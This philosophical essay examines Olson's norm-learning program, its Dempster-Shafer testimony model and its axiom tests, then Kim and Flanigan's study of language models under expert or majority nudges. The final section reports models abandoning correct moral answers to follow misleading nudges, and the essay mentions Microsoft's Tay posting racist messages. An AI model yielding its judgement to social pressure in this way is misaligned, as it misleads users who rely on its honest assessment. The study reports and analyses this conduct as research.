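In Olson's theory, a normative belief has four parts: the people who hold it, a kind of behaviour, a context, and a status. The basic statuses are obligatory, impermissible and optional (neither required nor forbidden). For example, a family might believe that wearing shoes indoors is impermissible. Normative testimony has a single speaker instead of a group, and adds a fifth part, the situation in which she speaks. The situation matters because people sometimes say things they don't believe, especially when someone pressures them.

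To work out what a whole society believes, the program has to combine what many people say. Olson lays down six axioms for this:

1. People who agree strengthen one another's testimony, and people who disagree weaken it.
2. The order in which the program combines statements makes no difference.
3. The way it groups them makes no difference either, so it can add each new statement to a running total.
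4. Counting the same statement twice has no effect.
5. No speaker's testimony completely cancels another's.
6. The program never concludes that a group holds two incompatible beliefs, such as that shoes are obligatory and that they are not required.

The second axiom applies only to combining testimony from different people. Olson has another set of rules for one speaker who contradicts herself, for example because she changed her mind. Under those rules, a later statement often overrides an earlier one.

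### Shoes among the Flarps

Olson imagines visiting a society called the Flarps. In the library, a Flarp named Karli tells you that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, an employee named Demarcus, whose boss has been scolding him, yells, "Put on shoes!"

The program first needs a reliability score for each speaker, which is the chance that they are saying what they think. Olson suggests that hearers estimate this by asking how often they would be truthful in the speaker's situation. Flarps talk freely in their library, so Karli gets 0.9. Demarcus may only be trying to please his boss, so he gets 0.3. Olson admits that a program has no experience to base such estimates on.

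These scores measure only sincerity. It doesn't matter whether Karli is right about shoes, because the program is meant to learn what the Flarps think. The program therefore avoids Peter's problem of having to assess his housemates' moral judgement before he could believe them.

Olson then uses a theory of evidence developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It divides the weight of each piece of evidence, called its mass, among the possible answers. Karli's statement puts a mass of 0.9 on "not required", which covers both optional and impermissible. The other 0.1 stays uncommitted, because if Karli was insincere, her statement isn't evidence either way about whether shoes are required. Demarcus's statement puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 uncommitted.

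This is the main difference from ordinary probability, in which a 0.3 chance that the Flarps think shoes are obligatory implies a 0.7 chance that they don't. The theory also handles ambiguity well. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor and sees that nobody reacts. Throwing shells might be optional there or even obligatory, and the theory can assign mass to "optional or obligatory" without dividing it between the two.

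Dempster's rule for combining evidence starts by multiplying each of Karli's masses by each of Demarcus's:

| | Karli: not required (0.9) | Karli: uncommitted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus: obligatory (0.3)** | conflict: 0.27 | obligatory: 0.03 |
| **Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7)** | not required: 0.63 | uncommitted: 0.07 |

The two statements contradict each other, so the rule discards the 0.27 and divides the other three numbers by the 0.73 that remains. This gives about 0.86 for "not required", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.10 uncommitted.

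The program then calculates two numbers for each answer. *Belief* is the mass that directly supports the answer, and *plausibility* is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. For "not required", belief is 0.86, and plausibility is 0.96 because it also includes the uncommitted mass. Olson's program accepts an answer if the average of the two is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.91, so the program concludes that the Flarps think shoes aren't required. It can't determine whether they think shoes are optional or forbidden, because nobody has said anything that distinguishes the two.

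The conclusion barely passes the threshold. If Demarcus's reliability had been 0.4, the average would have been 0.89 and the program would have reached no conclusion. Olson says he chose the threshold arbitrarily and a lower one would make the program more gullible.

Even with this threshold, the program can attribute a belief to an entire society on the word of one sincere person. If Karli were the only speaker, a reliability of 0.8 would be enough, since belief would be 0.8 and plausibility 1. Olson acknowledges a risk of prejudice, because the program attributes the belief to Flarps it has never encountered.

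Rumours can also mislead the program. The fourth axiom stops it from counting Karli's statement twice, but two of her friends might repeat the statement without having opinions of their own. If each friend also scored 0.9, the program would treat the three statements as independent and raise the mass on "not required" from 0.9 to 0.999. Eleanor's brother's flatmate made the same mistake when he thought three people had worked out that eating meat is wrong.

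The fifth axiom requires a small change to Dempster's rule. If Karli had a reliability of 1, the rule would discard everything Demarcus said. Olson therefore has the program treat every speaker as slightly less than fully reliable.

### Gullible Joe

A program that simply adopted the norms of the people around it would adopt their bad norms too. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from what users wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, so Microsoft took it down. Olson's motto is that when in Rome, you should do what the Romans believe you should do, "unless the Romans are wrong".

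Tay's norms were false, but Olson argues that there would have been a problem even if they had been true. He borrows a story from Duncan Pritchard about Gullible Joe, who believes whatever anyone tells him. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know it is, because he would have believed his friends just as readily if the moon weren't made of cheese. A scientist who discovered the cheese with her instruments would know, because they would have given a different result if the moon had been made of rock.

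Olson thinks that a program which learns norms only from people is in Joe's position. His argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A true belief isn't knowledge if the same way of forming beliefs could easily have produced a false one.
2. A program that takes its norms only from people adopts whatever norms they teach it.
3. Its teachers could easily have taught it the opposite. They might have been joking, tired or malicious, or the program might have had different teachers.
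4. It would then have adopted a false norm.
5. So even when its norms are true, it doesn't know them.

The third step is the weak one. It is plausible if the teachers are anonymous Twitter users, but Olson means his conclusion to cover every norm that a program takes purely from other people. Suppose the teacher is Enoch's colleague Alon, who has thought about wars for years and takes the task seriously. He could not easily have given the opposite answer. If testimony failed whenever the learner might have had a worse teacher, ordinary testimony would fail too, because a traveller who asks the way to her hotel might have asked a liar. McShane argued that moral and non-moral testimony transmit warrant on the same terms, and nothing in these five steps counts against her view.

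The argument does show that the program needs some way of telling good teachers from bad ones. Its reliability scores might help with trolls, who often don't mean what they say, but a sincere racist would get a high score. A designer could try to score speakers for their moral judgement too, as Peter did when he found that Ada could explain cases he had missed. But Peter could already recognise some sexism for himself. A program with no moral judgement would be stuck in the circle that Cholbi described, unable to tell which teachers were right. This seems a better reason for building in a few moral principles than the argument about luck.

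### Checking with one's own eyes

Olson accepts that people can be lucky about ordinary facts too, as Joe was. But he thinks Joe could remedy this by joining the scientists and examining the moon, and a robot could do so by using its camera. A camera can't show that hitting people is wrong, so Olson thinks a norm needs support from a more basic norm, and that one from another, until we reach moral axioms that need no further support.

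Olson is right that we can't see wrongness the way we can see a stadium, but this matters less to testimony than he suggests. Joe could have checked what the moon was made of, but on Olson's own account he didn't know, because he hadn't checked. So being able to check a lucky belief doesn't make it knowledge. People also know many things they can no longer check, such as the name of a great-grandmother who died before they were born. They know these things because somebody was once in a position to know and passed the information on. Olson thinks people can know basic moral truths by intuition, so he should allow that somebody can be in a position to know those too.

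Moral axioms also differ from senses. The scientist's instruments respond to what the moon is made of, but an axiom stored in a program stays the same whether it is true or false. Olson could reply that the most basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, so there are no changes for the program to detect. But someone might still have given the program a false axiom, and how easily that could have happened depends on who wrote the axioms.

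Olson raises this objection himself. The axioms come from the programmers, so they seem to be just more testimony. He replies that there should be very few axioms, and that they should be so abstract that they depend little on the outlook of any one society. The programmers should choose them behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know their own place in society, which would make them a reliable source. Olson isn't sure that this answers the objection, and it does seem to concede that a program can learn values from reliable testimony. If it can learn from a careful programmer that harming people is wrong, it could presumably learn from an equally careful teacher that it is wrong to read someone's diary.

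Axioms may still be a sensible precaution, because people can closely examine seven sentences but not everything a robot will hear. Abstract axioms have drawbacks, though, since a flat ban on harm would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. Olson suggests that the axioms might instead supply only pro tanto reasons for and against an action, with a human making the final judgement.

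### The adoption rule

According to the rule that Olson prints, the program adopts a norm in either of two cases:

- It can derive the norm from its axioms together with what it knows about the world.
- It can't derive the norm, but some group of people believes it.

If the program has the axiom that harming people is impermissible, and its background knowledge classifies drunk driving as a kind of harming, it can derive that drunk driving is impermissible even if everyone tells it otherwise. But it can't derive anything about hats, so if people tell it that hats should come off indoors, it accepts that norm.

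This rule has a gap. Suppose the program's teachers all believe that drunk driving is optional. The program can't derive that norm, but a group of people believes it, so the second case applies. The program would then adopt both the norm that drunk driving is impermissible and the norm that it is optional. Olson clearly doesn't intend this, since he says elsewhere that the program rejects testimony that contradicts an axiom. The second case should therefore apply only when the program can't derive any norm that conflicts with the one it has been taught.

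The code that Olson prints has a similar condition. It may avoid the problem when someone asks an open question about the status of drunk driving, because any status the program has derived could then block what its teachers say. In his tests, at least, derived norms generally took precedence over what the teachers said.

### A world where hitting people is obligatory

Olson adapted his tests from the research in which psychologists asked children whether hitting would be all right if a school allowed it. He collected 109 norms from such studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional. He gave the program seven moral axioms. Six forbid harming people, lying, breaking agreements, acting unfairly, restricting people's freedom and keeping them from resources they need. The seventh requires helping others.

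In what he calls the Normal World, teachers gave the program the usual norms. In the Inverted World, they reversed every one, so that people supposedly ought to hit each other and eat with their fingers. A good learner should accept the strange table manners and reject the hitting. These were the numbers of correct answers:

| | Moral (of 34) | Conventional (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal World, with or without axioms | 34 | 75 |
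| Inverted World, without axioms | 0 | 75 |
| Inverted World, with axioms | 28 | 74 |

The zero is unsurprising, because a program without axioms cannot resist its teachers. More interestingly, the axioms protected most of the moral norms and hardly interfered with the conventions. The program made its one mistake about conventions because its background knowledge linked talking back to a teacher with harm. For 26 of its 28 correct moral answers, it also identified the axiom that Olson had listed as the reason. In one of the other two, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of restricting freedom, which is a minor error.

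The results are weaker evidence of how the program would cope with unfamiliar situations. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's background knowledge, including a rule that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, he chose the label that fitted his axioms. The tests show that the program can reach the right moral conclusions when somebody has supplied the right premises, but real teachers will say things nobody has prepared it for.

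The program's six mistakes about morality all involved the duty to help. It was right about all 27 norms that rested on a prohibition, but only one of the seven that rested on this duty. When its teachers told it not to help an injured person, it accepted this as a norm.

The reason is that the logic Olson uses treats prohibitions and duties differently. A prohibition applies to everything that falls under it, so if harming is forbidden and hitting is a kind of harming, hitting is forbidden too. A duty carries over from the specific to the general. If you must help an injured person, then you must help somebody, but a duty to help somebody doesn't mean you must help this injured person, because you could fulfil it by carrying a neighbour's shopping.

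Olson compares this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, such as not making false promises, and imperfect duties, which leave people to judge when and how to fulfil them. Four-year-old Tess had the same difficulty when her father told her to help others. She couldn't tell from that sentence whether her brother wanted help with his second boot, but she could learn by looking at his face. Olson suggests giving the program more specific duties, such as helping someone who is unconscious, or making it work out what harm would follow if it did nothing. The second idea seems more promising, because nobody could list every situation in which a person needs help.

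The program has "You should help others" built in as an axiom, but it still can't use that axiom to reject the instruction to leave an injured person alone. When teaching a child that hitting his brother is wrong, Olson says he would want the child to work it out from the value of a person, which the child already understands, rather than merely believe it. In Hills's terms, he prefers propagation to transmission. His program can trace a verdict back to an axiom, but it has no grasp of why harm is bad or why people need help, so it has only a small part of what Hills calls moral understanding.

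### How language models respond to a bare verdict

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, and they don't follow a rule like Olson's for deciding when to adopt a norm. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond to other people's verdicts. They used 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They compared each model's original answer with its answer when the question came with a "nudge", a remark that experts or most people favour one of the options. Like the verdict Eleanor got from her friend, the nudges gave no reasons.

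Helpful nudges favoured the answer that the researchers' sources counted as correct, and misleading nudges favoured the other one. With the most strongly worded nudges, the models changed their answers this often, on average:

| | Wrong answer corrected after a helpful nudge | Right answer abandoned after a misleading nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40% | 32% |
| Moral questions | 37% | 37% |

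On factual questions, the models were somewhat more likely to follow good advice than bad, but on moral questions the quality of the advice made no difference. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness". These are averages, and individual models differed widely. GPT-4o abandoned 13 per cent of its correct moral answers, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 per cent. Three of the nine models were more likely to follow bad advice than good on factual questions, though for one the difference was tiny.

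The moral result may also have arisen because the models were guessing. Before any nudge, they got only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions right, about what they would have scored by chance. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has no better grounds for her right answers than for her wrong ones, so a nudge should move her equally often in either direction. The models would therefore have looked directionally blind on any subject they knew nothing about. Even GPT-4o scored below 50 per cent, so there may have been something wrong with the questions or their format.

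Kim and Flanigan try to rule out some of these explanations. They look separately at highly confident answers from the seven models whose confidence they could measure. Misleading nudges overturned 41 per cent of the correct moral answers in this group, but only 19 per cent of the correct factual ones. This suggests that the models really did give way more easily on moral questions. But a model can be confident and still be right no more often than chance, so this result doesn't show that the models would still have been directionally blind if they had been better at the moral questions.

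It also isn't obvious that a model should have resisted the nudges. If you have no idea which answer is right and hear that experts favour one, it is usually sensible to switch to that answer. Switching didn't help in this experiment because each nudge came in a helpful and a misleading version, and the wording didn't show which was which. To tell them apart, a model already needed some grasp of the answer. Peter had the same problem when he tried to grade his housemates' judgements using only his own.

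Every nudge mentioned experts or a majority, so these results don't show how models respond when a user simply says "You're wrong". Appeals to experts had more effect than appeals to the majority, so a bare contradiction from one user might have less effect than either. But models may not need much pressure to change a moral answer. Kim and Flanigan cite 2025 work by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in which the yes-or-no framing of a question could reverse a model's moral decision. The models Kim and Flanigan tested are also fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

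Asking the models to reason before answering made them easier to sway. On moral questions, models that reasoned first abandoned 51 per cent of their correct answers after a misleading nudge and corrected 51 per cent of their wrong ones after a helpful nudge. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of written reasoning from cases in which a model had followed a misleading nudge. The reasoning reached the right conclusion before the model gave the wrong answer in about a third of the factual cases, but in only 16 per cent of the moral ones. In most of the others, the nudge had influenced the reasoning itself. Krügel and colleagues suspected that people, similarly, may accept a verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards.

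Kim and Flanigan also instructed the models to judge each question independently of what other people think. The models then abandoned only 16 per cent of their correct moral answers after a misleading nudge, but they corrected only 17 per cent of their wrong ones after a helpful nudge. The instruction made them harder to mislead but hard to correct as well. Roughly the same thing happened to Peter when he refused to take his housemates' word.
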